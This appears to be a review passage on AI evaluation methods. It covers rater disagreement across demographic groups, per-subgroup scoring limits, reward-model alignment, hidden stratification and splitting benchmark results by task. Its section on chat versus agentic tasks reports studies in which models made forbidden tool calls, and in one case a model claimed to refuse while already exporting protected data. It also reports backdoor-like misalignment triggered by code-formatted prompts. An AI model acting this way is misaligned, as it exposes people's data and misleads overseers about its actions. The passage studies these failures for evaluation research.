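Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, extended the approach to images with a dataset called DIVE. They recruited 30 groups of raters of similar size in the US and UK, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. The final 637 raters judged 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it, and each person saw about 50.

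Different groups stood out for different types of harm. For each image, the researchers drew five ratings from one group and five from all other raters. They repeated the draw 100 times and counted the image if, in at least half the draws, the group's average rating was unsafe and the others' average was safe. Among images chosen for bias or stereotypes, the South Asian, Latine and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images that the other raters judged safe, and Gen Z raters flagged more than older raters. Age made little difference for violent and sexually explicit images. South Asian raters still flagged several extra images of both kinds, and Black raters flagged several extra violent ones. Women flagged 9 to 14 extra images in every category.

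Rastogi and colleagues chose images on which trained safety raters had disagreed, so these counts aren't rates for images in general. The repeated draws are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each image had only about six ratings from each ethnic group, and a hundred draws of five mostly reused the same people. Shuffling the group labels, as in the test of the association index, would show how many such images to expect by chance.

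The average differences between groups were small. If a Black and a White rater score the same kind of image for harm to themselves, the Black rater has a 0.57 probability of giving the higher score, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.55 for women and men, and 0.503 for Gen Z and Gen X, which was statistically significant but too small to matter. The gaps for gender and ethnicity shrank when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, so some of the disagreement depends on whether raters are judging harm to themselves or to others.

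Raters can also disagree within a group that an evaluator would normally treat as one. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested language models for harms to disabled people, such as telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check an egg. Three models answered 175 prompts, and two of four raters judged each of the 525 responses. All four had lived experience of disability, yet the two raters disagreed on 27.2% of the responses. Agreement was lowest on pity (a chance-corrected score of 0.09) and on erasure, where a response ignores a disability that matters (0.18). It was highest on physical harm and stereotyping. A fifth rater settled the disputed cases, which raised the overall harm rate from 17.5% to 23.6%.

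With only four raters, we can't tell whether a disagreement comes from their different disabilities or from other differences between them as individuals. When they separately rated the prompts for harm, their median scores ranged from 2 to 4 out of 5, but they ranked the harm categories in almost the same order. The raters therefore seem to differ more in personal strictness than in their views. Kim and colleagues also report that each rater gave the highest scores to categories close to their own experience, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings.

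### How much demographics explain

If ethnicity and gender shaped judgements of safety in a general way, the same groups should stand out in DICES and in DIVE. Mostly they don't:

| Group | Index in DICES (conversations) | Index in DIVE (images) |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| White women | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Latine women | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Black women | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Asian women | 0.54 | 1.05 (East Asian), 1.15 (South Asian) |

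Only the result for Black women is about the same on both tasks. The material and rating scales differ, so the groups might really behave differently on the two tasks, but chance variation in small groups could also produce these reversals. DIVE's clearest results are for Black Gen Z raters (1.39) and Black millennials (1.30), the only combined groups whose results remain significant after correction.

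In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) used demographics to predict individual ratings in five datasets. They describe the demographic signal as weak in DICES and stronger for toxic comments, offensive text, politeness and conversations between doctors and patients. Their model, which has separate components that can specialize in different groups, predicted ratings of toxic comments better than every alternative for every group. On DICES it did worse than a general language model. However, they used all 123 DICES raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, and careless ratings would weaken any real pattern.

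The weak signal in DICES is not unusual. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, reports that demographics don't consistently explain differences on tasks such as judging sentiment or the similarity of two words. *Beyond Consensus* also warns against the ecological fallacy, assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In DIVE, the probability of 0.57 means a White rater would give the higher score in about 43% of comparisons with a Black rater, if ties count as half. Adding one Black rater to a panel of five would therefore do little to represent Black raters' views.

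### Expertise, locale and values

Demographic labels are easy to collect because raters can report their age or ethnicity in seconds. Aroyo and colleagues call these labels proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly. For many tests, a non-demographic label is more closely related to the likely reason raters disagree.

Judgments can differ with raters' expertise. In DICES, safety specialists also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of them. The specialists chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on only 4%. The specialists also write the rating guidelines, so the gap could reflect a stricter standard as well as greater skill. Similarly, DIVE's researchers can't separate the effects of training from those of background, because they don't know the demographics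 of the trained safety raters.

Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared raters by region, using D3, in which 4,309 people from eight world regions rated social media posts for offensiveness. Six regions had a significant index, and three of them, Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22), remained significant after correction. This is stronger evidence than DICES provides for ethnicity within the US. But grouping raters by region can also hide differences. The index for the region around China was 1.00, which suggests no pattern, but it was 2.23 for raters over 50 there and 0.41 for those aged 30 to 50.

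Some datasets record annotators' beliefs more directly. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators differ, lists political ideology in one dataset and moral values in another. Such labels are rare. Only three of the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* report political leanings, while 33 report age.

Any subgroup label describes how a particular pool of people judged particular items. If members agree with each other more than with outsiders, and the pattern reappears with new raters, evaluators can justify reporting the subgroup's ratings separately and scoring a model against each group's ratings. They still can't tell from the label why members agree. If Black raters flag an image that others pass, the reason could be personal experience of racism, knowledge of a stereotype that the others didn't recognise, or a different reading of the word "harmful". An evaluator would have to ask them,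 as Rastogi and colleagues did by inviting written comments with every rating.

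## Whether a model serves each rater subgroup equally well

When members of a group share judgements that outsiders don't, an evaluator can score the same model outputs against that group's own labels. Evaluators usually score against the majority vote on each item instead. A model that always agrees with that vote scores 100%, regardless of how the outvoted raters labelled the items.

### Accuracy per rater and per subgroup

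The accuracy for a rater is the share of that person's labels that the model's outputs match. An evaluator can calculate the accuracy for a subgroup by averaging over its members or by pooling all their labels. The results differ when some people label much more than others. Suppose one member labelled 900 items and the model matches 90% of those labels, while nine others labelled 100 items each and the model matches 60% of theirs. The pooled accuracy is 75%, but the average over the ten people is 63%. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) recommends averaging over raters, because a pooled score favours those who label the most items. It uses F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, instead of accuracy.

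The worst-subgroup score is the lowest of the subgroup accuracies, so high accuracy on a large subgroup can't mask low accuracy on another. However, small subgroups have the noisiest results, so the lowest score is often partly due to bad luck.

### The limit on a single answer

If two groups want different answers to the same item, a model that gives everyone one answer must disappoint one of them. Suppose every item has two possible labels, and groups A and B choose different labels on a share d of the items. On those items, the model's answer matches exactly one group. On the other 1 − d, it can match both. Adding up the two accuracies gives

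accuracy for A + accuracy for B ≤ 2(1 − d) + d = 2 − d

With d = 0.2, the two accuracies can add up to at most 180%. If group A supplies 90% of the ratings, the model's choices on the disputed items have these results, assuming it makes no mistakes on the rest:

| Disputed items on which the model sides with A | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 80% | 98% |
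| Three quarters | 95% | 85% | 94% |
| Half | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| None | 80% | 100% | 82% |

A developer who maximizes the overall score will choose the first row, which has a worst-subgroup score of 80%. That row would still have the highest overall score if A supplied only 51% of the ratings, but siding with A on every disputed item would then score just 0.2 points higher than an even split.

The limit also helps distinguish items the model gets wrong for both groups from items where it can match only one. A model that scores 92% for A and 78% for B has a total of 170%, which is 10 points below the limit. Each item it gets wrong for both groups loses two matches, so these errors make up 5% of the items. Better training could fix them. The gap between the groups comes from the disputed items, where the model matches A 85% of the time. More capability would not close that gap, because each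 additional match with B on those items means one fewer match with A.

Members of real groups also disagree with each other. When a model is scored against individual labels, its best possible score on an item is the share of raters who chose the most popular label. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, no single answer can match more than 60% of their labels.

### Separating stable opinions from slips

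Raters also make slips, which make the limit seem lower than it is. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a way to correct for this. They define a rater's primary label as the one that the person would give most often if they labelled the same item repeatedly, paying attention each time and not remembering earlier answers. For items with two possible labels, the method has four steps:

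1. Estimate the flip rate f, the chance that a label differs from the rater's primary label. When someone labels an item twice, the labels differ if exactly one is a slip. The rate of self-contradiction is therefore r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. Remove the expected slips. If a share p of the raters chose a label, the estimated share who hold it as a stable opinion is (p − f) / (1 − 2f), or zero if this is negative.
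3. Draw about ten labels for each item from the adjusted shares.
4. Score the model's single answer against every label drawn.

Raters rarely label the same item more than twice, so Gordon and colleagues pool repeated labels from items with similar levels of disagreement. Their Jigsaw dataset has 1.8 million online comments that raters marked as toxic or not. On comments split about 60–40, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.176. If six raters call a comment toxic and four don't, the adjusted split is about 65–35. For datasets without repeated labels, they estimate f from how well a recommender algorithm predicts each rater's labels from those of similar raters.

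Gordon and colleagues then took a popular model from a public competition and trained it on the Jigsaw data. Its ROC AUC was 0.973 when measured against majority votes and 0.726 when measured against the raters' estimated stable opinions. ROC AUC is the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one, so guessing would give 0.5. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 0.95 to 0.73, but this compares the best published model with an oracle, an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority's label.

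The oracle's ROC AUC was 0.734, so the real model was close to it. The oracle gives only yes-or-no answers, so a model with graded scores could in principle rank the comments better. The oracle caught only 49% of the stable "toxic" opinions. The rest came from people whom the other raters had outvoted on that comment, so a model that perfectly copied the majority would miss them all.

For other tasks, Gordon and colleagues report the oracle's accuracy against individual labels, before and after removing the estimated slips:

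| Task | All labels | Slips removed |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of news articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |

A majority vote is a reasonable answer key for the last two tasks, but it hides a lot of disagreement in the first two. The credibility figures are weak evidence because they come from 50 articles and 26 raters, with no repeated labels.

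The method removes only some of the noise. Gordon and colleagues tested it on 577 comments that at least one rater had labelled three or more times, using each person's most frequent answer as their true opinion. The adjustment brought the measured accuracy 27% closer to the accuracy for those true opinions. A more serious problem for subgroups is that the method treats every minority label as a slip if the flip rate is higher than the minority's share of the labels. The answer key could therefore omit the views of a small group that consistently dissents. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to avoid this in *NUTMEG* with a model that uses information about raters' backgrounds to discard careless labels but keep disagreements that follow group lines. The model recovered the true labels better than traditional methods did, but the test used synthetic data, in which the researchers had built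 in the group differences.

### Reward models and demographic groups

Labels that favour one group can also affect a chatbot through its reward model. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured whose opinions seven open reward models favour. One source of questions was OpinionQA, a collection of 493 questions from US opinion surveys with answers from 60 demographic groups. Yang gave a reward model each question with each possible answer and converted the scores r into shares with the softmax function:

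share of answer a = exp(r(a)) / sum of exp(r) over all the answers

For example, reward model scores of 1, 0 and −1 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Yang then compared these shares with those of each demographic group. For ordered answers such as "agree", "neutral" and "disagree", the distance is the amount of probability that would have to move, multiplied by the number of steps it would move. If a group's answers split 40%, 30% and 30%, the distance is 0.48 out of a possible 2. The score for that question is 1 − 0.48/2, or 0.76, and the alignment score is the average over all the questions.

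Alignment scores depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, a dataset of people in 75 countries rating conversations with language models, alignment with all participants combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. The order of the groups was more consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67, where 1 means an identical order. People from the American South, those with less formal education and those with incomes below $30,000 ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political ideologies ranked low. The correlation was high for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but close to zero for citizenship (0.05).

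This consistency is weaker evidence of shared opinions than it seems. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would have no opinions, but it would still rank the groups by similarity. Its flat distribution would be closest to groups whose members are evenly divided and furthest from groups whose members mostly choose the same answer. People at the political extremes could rank low for that reason alone. Yang collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

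Yang also tested whether describing a group in the prompt would bring a reward model closer to that group's opinions. Three ways of writing the description had only small effects, and most models matched the groups better without any description.

### Predicting individual raters

A reward model can also be tested on how well it predicts each person's choices. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) used 26,876 preference pairs from 1,391 PRISM participants, training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on most of the participants and testing it on 278 others. The model chose the answer the person preferred in 64.00% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

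PRISM participants also rated answers from 0 to 100, and they used the scale differently. Some gave high ratings to almost everything, and some used only the middle of the scale. Raj's method therefore fits a line for each rater:

predicted rating = slope × reward + baseline

A rater may have supplied only six ratings, so the method pulls each person's slope and baseline towards the average for all raters. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) on ratings that the method had not seen:

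| Correction | Typical error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| A separate line, pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

The last row is an 8.58% improvement over fitting one line for everyone. Most of that gain came from learning how generous each rater was, since a large part of it remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they carried no information about the answers. The correction also doesn't change which answer the model prefers as long as the slope is positive, as it was for all but one of 1,394 raters. If a rater disagrees with the model about which answer is better, the correction predicts their ratings more accurately, but the model still prefers the answer they like less.

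Knowing a rater's demographic group was a poor substitute for knowing the individual rater. Raj compared the fitted lines by age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and the baseline remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variation.

In a larger comparison, *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms that predict individual ratings on 46 English datasets to see which people they predict badly. They gave each rater a disagreement score, the average share of other raters who rated the same text differently. They also recorded how much of the dataset each rater left unrated.

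Predictions were worse for raters who disagreed more with others. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared rating range (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a 100-point scale, that could raise a typical error from 20 points to about 25. The number of labels a rater gave made no detectable difference (p = 0.158).

The study is correlational, so it doesn't show that a developer could discard a dissenter's labels without harm. The data also can't show how much of the extra error comes from careless raters and how much from careful raters with unusual views. Only errors on careful dissenters would mean the algorithms serve a minority badly.

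In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected enough ratings to study disagreement about individual answers. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, they had 25 people rate each of 15 answers. They also had 25 people choose the answer they preferred in each of 500 pairs. They compared these judgements with scores from 56 language models, 6 leading reward models and 4 language model judges. The models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when the raters disagreed about an answer or when the answers were of similar quality.

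Some of this decline is probably a statistical effect. When raters are deeply divided, their average ratings tend to bunch near the middle of the scale, and correlations shrink when there is little variation. The comparison also uses the average of 25 people, so it can't show whether the models match one group's preferences more closely than another's. Testing that would require comparing the models with each group's average separately.

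### What to do about a badly served group

A developer who finds a reliable gap between groups still has to decide what to change. One position is to keep majority rule, because it counts every rater equally, averages out individual mistakes and satisfies the most people on each item. The objection is that a group that is always in the minority loses every dispute. The majority group among raters may also not be the majority among users. In the example with d = 0.2, if half of the users belonged to group B, a model trained to match A would satisfy users 90% of the time on average instead of 98%.

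*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) still decides labels by vote but lets the developer choose who votes. Its model predicts how each rater would label an item, draws a jury with the specified composition and returns the jury's collective verdict. A jury on online harassment, for example, might include more women and Black people, who are common targets. In a field evaluation, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications. The developer must still decide who belongs on the jury, but the method makes that decision explicit. If the findings of Lowmanstone and colleagues also hold for this model, its predictions will be least accurate for the dissenting jurors it is meant to include.

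Another approach is to raise the worst subgroup's score. In the example, this means agreeing with each group on half of the disputed items, which raises B's accuracy from 80% to 90% but lowers the overall score from 98% to 90%. Whether that is fair depends partly on which disputed items the model agrees with B on. Accuracy counts every item equally, so a model could reach 90% for both groups by agreeing with B only on the trivial disputed items. Gordon and colleagues suggest weighting errors by how much they matter to each rater, which would help, but few datasets record this. The worst score also depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. Dividing B into smaller groups might reveal a subgroup that fares even worse, or one that only seems to because it has few raters.

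A separate model for each person or group would avoid the 2 − d limit, because A and B could each get the answer they want. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes work in which a model with a separate output for each rater did at least as well overall as one trained on majority votes. But Yang's prompts and Raj's corrections show that simple forms of personalization can leave a model's preferences almost unchanged. Using one model per group also assumes that the group's members agree. *Beyond Consensus* warns that such models can flatten differences within a group and produce stereotypes when data is scarce. These models also need personal information that users may not want to give.

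Personalization is impossible when a decision affects everyone. A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, even if its model perfectly predicts a 60–40 split in opinion. In such cases a developer can adopt one policy, state it openly and accept that some people will reject it. The evaluator then scores the model against the policy and reports each group's disagreement separately, so that objections to the policy don't count as model errors. Legitimacy is still a problem, because whoever writes the policy decides which group loses. Users who dislike one chatbot's policy could in theory switch to another, but the alternatives may be too similar. Jiang and colleagues compared 25 language models on open-ended prompts and found that different models often gave nearly the same answer. For example, most of the models' metaphors for time involved a river.

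The most useful guide to choosing a remedy seems to be whether the same decision must apply to everyone. A requested poem affects only the person who asked for it, so there is little reason to give everyone the majority's favourite. Content moderation needs a common rule, and the group scores show which groups that rule serves less well, but not how large a gap is acceptable. *Beyond Consensus* found that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps between groups without defining what result would count as fair. A developer who plans to act on such gaps should choose a standard before seeing the scores, such as a minimum accuracy for every group, and check that it is possible under the 2 − d limit.

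## Splitting results by task category

A task category is a group of test items that require the same kind of work, such as algebra or multi-step tool use. Whoever builds the evaluation decides what counts as the same kind of work, and that choice determines which weaknesses the results can show.

### Where to draw the borders

Suppose a model has access to a bank's records and email. A test item asks it to work out the interest owed on 40 overdue loans and email a summary to the branch manager. At least five labels would fit:

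| Way of dividing items | This item's stratum | Other items in the stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Finance | Explaining a tax rule |
| Skill | Multi-step arithmetic | Scaling a recipe for 200 guests |
| Difficulty | Medium | Anything that comparable models get right about half the time |
| Format | Multi-step tool use | Booking a flight |
| Checkability | Partly checkable | Writing a report around a calculated figure |

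Suppose the model gets the interest right but emails the summary to all 40 customers. This failure lowers its finance and arithmetic scores, although it handled both correctly. Only the split by format groups the failure with similar ones.

Subject labels take the least work to get, because many benchmarks come with them, and scores can differ widely between subjects. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of MATH, a set of competition problems, in which scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74% and the overall score was 54%. Skill labels can be narrower and closer to something a developer could train. In *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on MATH problems about combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on those that use trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.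 The drawback of skill labels is that someone has to judge which skill each item needs, and many items need several.

Difficulty depends on who attempts the item. If an evaluator labels items as hard because the tested model got them wrong, the model will inevitably do badly on hard items, so the label has to come from people or other models.

The choice of grader depends partly on whether a program or an answer key can check the answer, and an item's subject is a poor guide to whether one can. *Who Defines "Best"?* examined 135,634 votes from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. The site had labelled 8,035 of the prompts as mathematics, but a language model judged that only 2,773 of them had a definite answer. When one response was right and the other wrong, users picked the right one 74% of the time. When both were right, they still chose a winner 56% of the time. A "mathematics" score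 from such votes therefore mixes correctness with style of explanation. In the history and geopolitics category, about 40% of the prompts concerned disputes on which reasonable people differ, so those prompts have no answer key.

### Hidden stratification

Any list of categories leaves some out, and a model can fail on a subset that has no label of its own. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call the presence of such subsets hidden stratification. Their paper, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

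The most worrying case involved pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A model trained on a public collection of chest X-rays recognised it with a ROC AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube commonly used to treat the condition. The ROC AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, which were the untreated patients whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. The model could score well partly by detecting the treatment, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

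The radiologist's search is an example of error auditing, one of three detection methods in the paper. An auditor can find subsets that nobody thought of in advance, but has to notice the pattern in the errors and can easily miss a rare subset.

In schema completion, experts list the subsets before the test and label every test case by subset. Researchers applied this to a model that detects hip fractures. It found 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. These rates imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, including about four of the 38 subtle ones, so 6% of the fractures produced about a third of the misses. Schema completion is slow, and it can't reveal a subset that the experts left off the list.

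The third method clusters the cases within a class by the model's internal features, and a person then examines the clusters with very different error rates. On the chest X-rays, 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster, so the method would have pointed to the problem. It failed on MURA, a set of X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands labelled normal or abnormal. The ROC AUC was 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for images with degenerative joint disease, but the high-error and low-error clusters contained similar shares of both. A model can therefore have a weak subset even when its clusters look alike.

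The low score for joint disease may be partly due to the original labels, which marked only 60% of the cases with joint disease as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also doubt that the low score matters much clinically, because joint disease is rarely urgent.

Later work has tried to make the clusters more dependable. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) explains why clustering should work. If two subsets look identical in the model's internal features, the model has to treat them identically, so a large gap in accuracy implies that the features separate the subsets at least partly. In tests on four image tasks, using the worst cluster's score to estimate the score on the worst true subset gave less than half the error, on average, of using the overall score. But the researchers warn that too many clusters produce spurious weak groups, which make a model seem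 worse than it is.

Clusters can also be hard to interpret. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for hospitals that don't record details such as a patient's age or the image quality. Its method, CAPRA, predicts these details from the image itself and uses a small labelled set to correct the predicted probabilities. The resulting groups have readable names, such as "image quality: fair". When five existing training methods used these groups on three datasets, accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy averaged over the diagnoses fell in four of the comparisons, by up to 8.5 points. CAPRA shares the main limit of schema completion. It covers only the details that someone chose in advance, so it would have found the chest drains only if "drain" had been on the list.

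### Finding weak categories in language models

Language model benchmarks have hidden subsets too, and two recent methods search for them automatically. They describe each weak group in words, whereas Benchmark Harmony, which also groups items automatically, condenses the groups into one number.

EvalTree sorts the items by skill, in four steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each item needs, leaving out the item's specific content.
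2. An embedding model converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar skills have similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups, then divides each group again, until every item stands alone. The result is a tree.
4. Starting from the single items, a language model writes a description for each larger branch that covers everything below it.

The search for weaknesses starts at the top of the tree. At each branch, a statistical test checks whether the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold the user has chosen. The program reports a branch only if its sub-branches are also weak, apart from those with too few items to test. If a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic operations, the program skips "algebra" and continues down to the weak part, such as abstract algebra.

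Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree on invented results for an imaginary model with ten planted weaknesses, and it usually recovered these better than two earlier methods did. They also generated new training problems aimed at the weaknesses that EvalTree had found in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on these problems raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as training on the same number of general mathematics problems. This suggests that the weaknesses were real and that training could reduce them, although the evidence comes from two small models, one for maths and one for code.

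The method of Bohacek and colleagues, Competency Gaps, takes its categories from inside a model. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, or concepts. Each concept has a written label, which is also machine-generated. If a concept c has activation aᵢ on item i, and the model's score on that item is mᵢ, then

score for concept c = (a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

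A concept's score on a benchmark is the average of the item scores, weighted by how active the concept was on each item. For example, if a concept has an activation of 0.6 on an item that the model got right, and 0.3 and 0.1 on two items that it got wrong, its score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.6. The concept's final score is the unweighted average of its scores on all the benchmarks in which it appears.

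The researchers applied this to Llama 3.1 8B on ten benchmarks, with a dictionary of more than 45,000 concepts. The model did best on concepts related to coding and to expressing a commitment to help. Its weakest concepts included politely rejecting inappropriate requests, maintaining professional boundaries, cooking times and palindromes. The method also shows gaps in the benchmarks, which together never activated 314 of the concepts, including one about the assistant explaining why it needs more information.

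Many of these concept-level results need human review. A language model judged only 4.9% to 34.5% of the concepts in the dictionary relevant, depending on the benchmark. One of the weak concepts was adjusting the contrast of photographs, which Llama 3.1 8B can't do because it handles only text. Text about image editing had activated the concept. Bohacek and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept can score badly just because it tends to appear in the hardest items.

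### Checking a weak category on fresh items

One objection to both methods is that searching enough subsets will almost always turn up a bad one by chance. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of success on every item, so no category is weak. If an evaluator divides 2,000 items into 100 categories of 20, there is an 82% chance that at least one category will score 45% or lower. The evaluator would then report that category as a serious weakness.

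The remedy is to retest the suspected category on items that were not used in the search. In the example, where the weakness is false, the model would most likely score about 70% on 20 new items, with less than a 2% chance of scoring 45% or lower again. If the weakness were real, the score would probably stay low.

Zeng and colleagues included this check in their evaluation. They randomly split each benchmark, searched for weaknesses in one part, and measured the model's performance on the matching items in the other. Performance on those items was generally below the threshold. It was also lower than for the weaknesses found by the two earlier methods. Weaknesses found on MATH also generally held up on CollegeMath, a separate benchmark. The check is especially important because EvalTree runs a test at many branches without correcting for the number of tests.

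Competency Gaps has weaker support on this point. Bohacek and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the items each time. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014 on a 0-to-1 scale. But any two runs share most of their items, so a concept that scored badly by chance would keep scoring badly. The researchers also repeated the analysis with an autoencoder built for a different model and found similar themes among the weak concepts. This is evidence that the themes don't depend on one autoencoder, but both analyses used the same benchmark items.

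Some gaps between categories are too large to be explained by the number of comparisons made. *Who Defines "Best"?* compared each model's win rate in a category with its win rate elsewhere. In mathematics, minimax-m1 had 138 wins and 30 losses, a win rate more than 8 standard errors above its rate in other categories. With 53 models and 53 medium-sized categories, there are at most 2,809 such comparisons, and chance would rarely produce even one gap of 4.5 standard errors among them.

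Checking a result on fresh items helps rule out chance, but the new items can have the same fault as the original test. On Chatbot Arena data, EvalTree identified a branch about ethical communication in sensitive contexts where two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. New votes from the same site would probably have shown the same apparent weakness in GPT-4, so someone had to read the items to find the real reason.

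### Chat and agentic tasks

The difference between chat and agentic tasks deserves particular attention in safety tests. In an agentic task, the model acts through tools, such as a database or an email account, usually over several steps. Developers have traditionally trained and tested refusals in chat, where the model only has to write the right reply.

Models that behave well in chat don't always behave well in agentic tasks. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard RLHF on a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, led to good behaviour in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Whether the training seemed to have worked would therefore have depended on which type of test was used.

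Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote matched versions of 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. In one version the model could only reply in text, and in another it also had tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. A program flagged a tool call as unsafe if it broke one of 20 rules, for example by requesting protected health data. The last column of the table covers only the requests the model had refused in chat.

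| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all requests | Unsafe tool call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama would look equally safe in a chat test, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often as Llama on requests that the model had refused in chat. Command R's low figure is misleading because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

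The format may not account for the whole gap. Only the tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the format. The instructions that came with the tools also mattered. Replacing neutral instructions with explicit safety reminders lowered the figure in the last column from 25% to 3% for Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

These are fairly small open models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, for cases where the model's final message refuses the request although it has already attempted the forbidden action in the same run. One model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while it was querying and exporting the protected data. Even with safety reminders in the instructions, this happened 219 times across the six models in about 4,500 planned attempts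 to provoke a violation, a rate of roughly 5%. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe, since a model that never refuses can't fail in this way. The paper therefore uses the share of runs without any forbidden call as its main safety score.

The format of a chat question can matter even without tools. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary chat and code with deliberate security flaws. Earlier work had found that training on such code alone can make a model misbehave broadly, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, under 0.4% of the model's answers to standard test questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the model was instructed to write its answers to the same questions as Python strings. Models trained on insecure code first and then on up to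 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour could also pass the standard test and fail when the prompt resembled code. It may therefore be useful to split safety test results by how closely each prompt resembles the training data that caused the bad behaviour.

"Agentic" may itself be too broad a category. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared training on a safe teacher's behaviour with training on an unsafe teacher's. Both were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its models learned through reinforcement learning to respect the limits of their permissions, and this generalized to new tasks, but rule-breaking also generalized when the reward encouraged it.

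*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) also provides evidence that safety training on agentic tasks can last, since 84% of the gains survived a second round of training for helpfulness. The researchers had expected a dramatic loss, as in earlier work on chat. A developer who wants safe agents thus has some reason to train on agentic tasks directly and to report results for several kinds of agentic tasks separately.

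### Who sets the weights

Most readers still want an overall ranking after the results are split, which requires deciding how much each category counts. On LMArena, the weights depend on what visitors happen to type. *Who Defines "Best"?* found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development or AI. More than 1,000 were plain greetings such as "hi there", and users picked a winner in 79% of those, although the replies often barely differed.

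The ranking of models also varied by category. The ranking for applied engineering had a correlation above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the correlation for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the top 20 overall, yet three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

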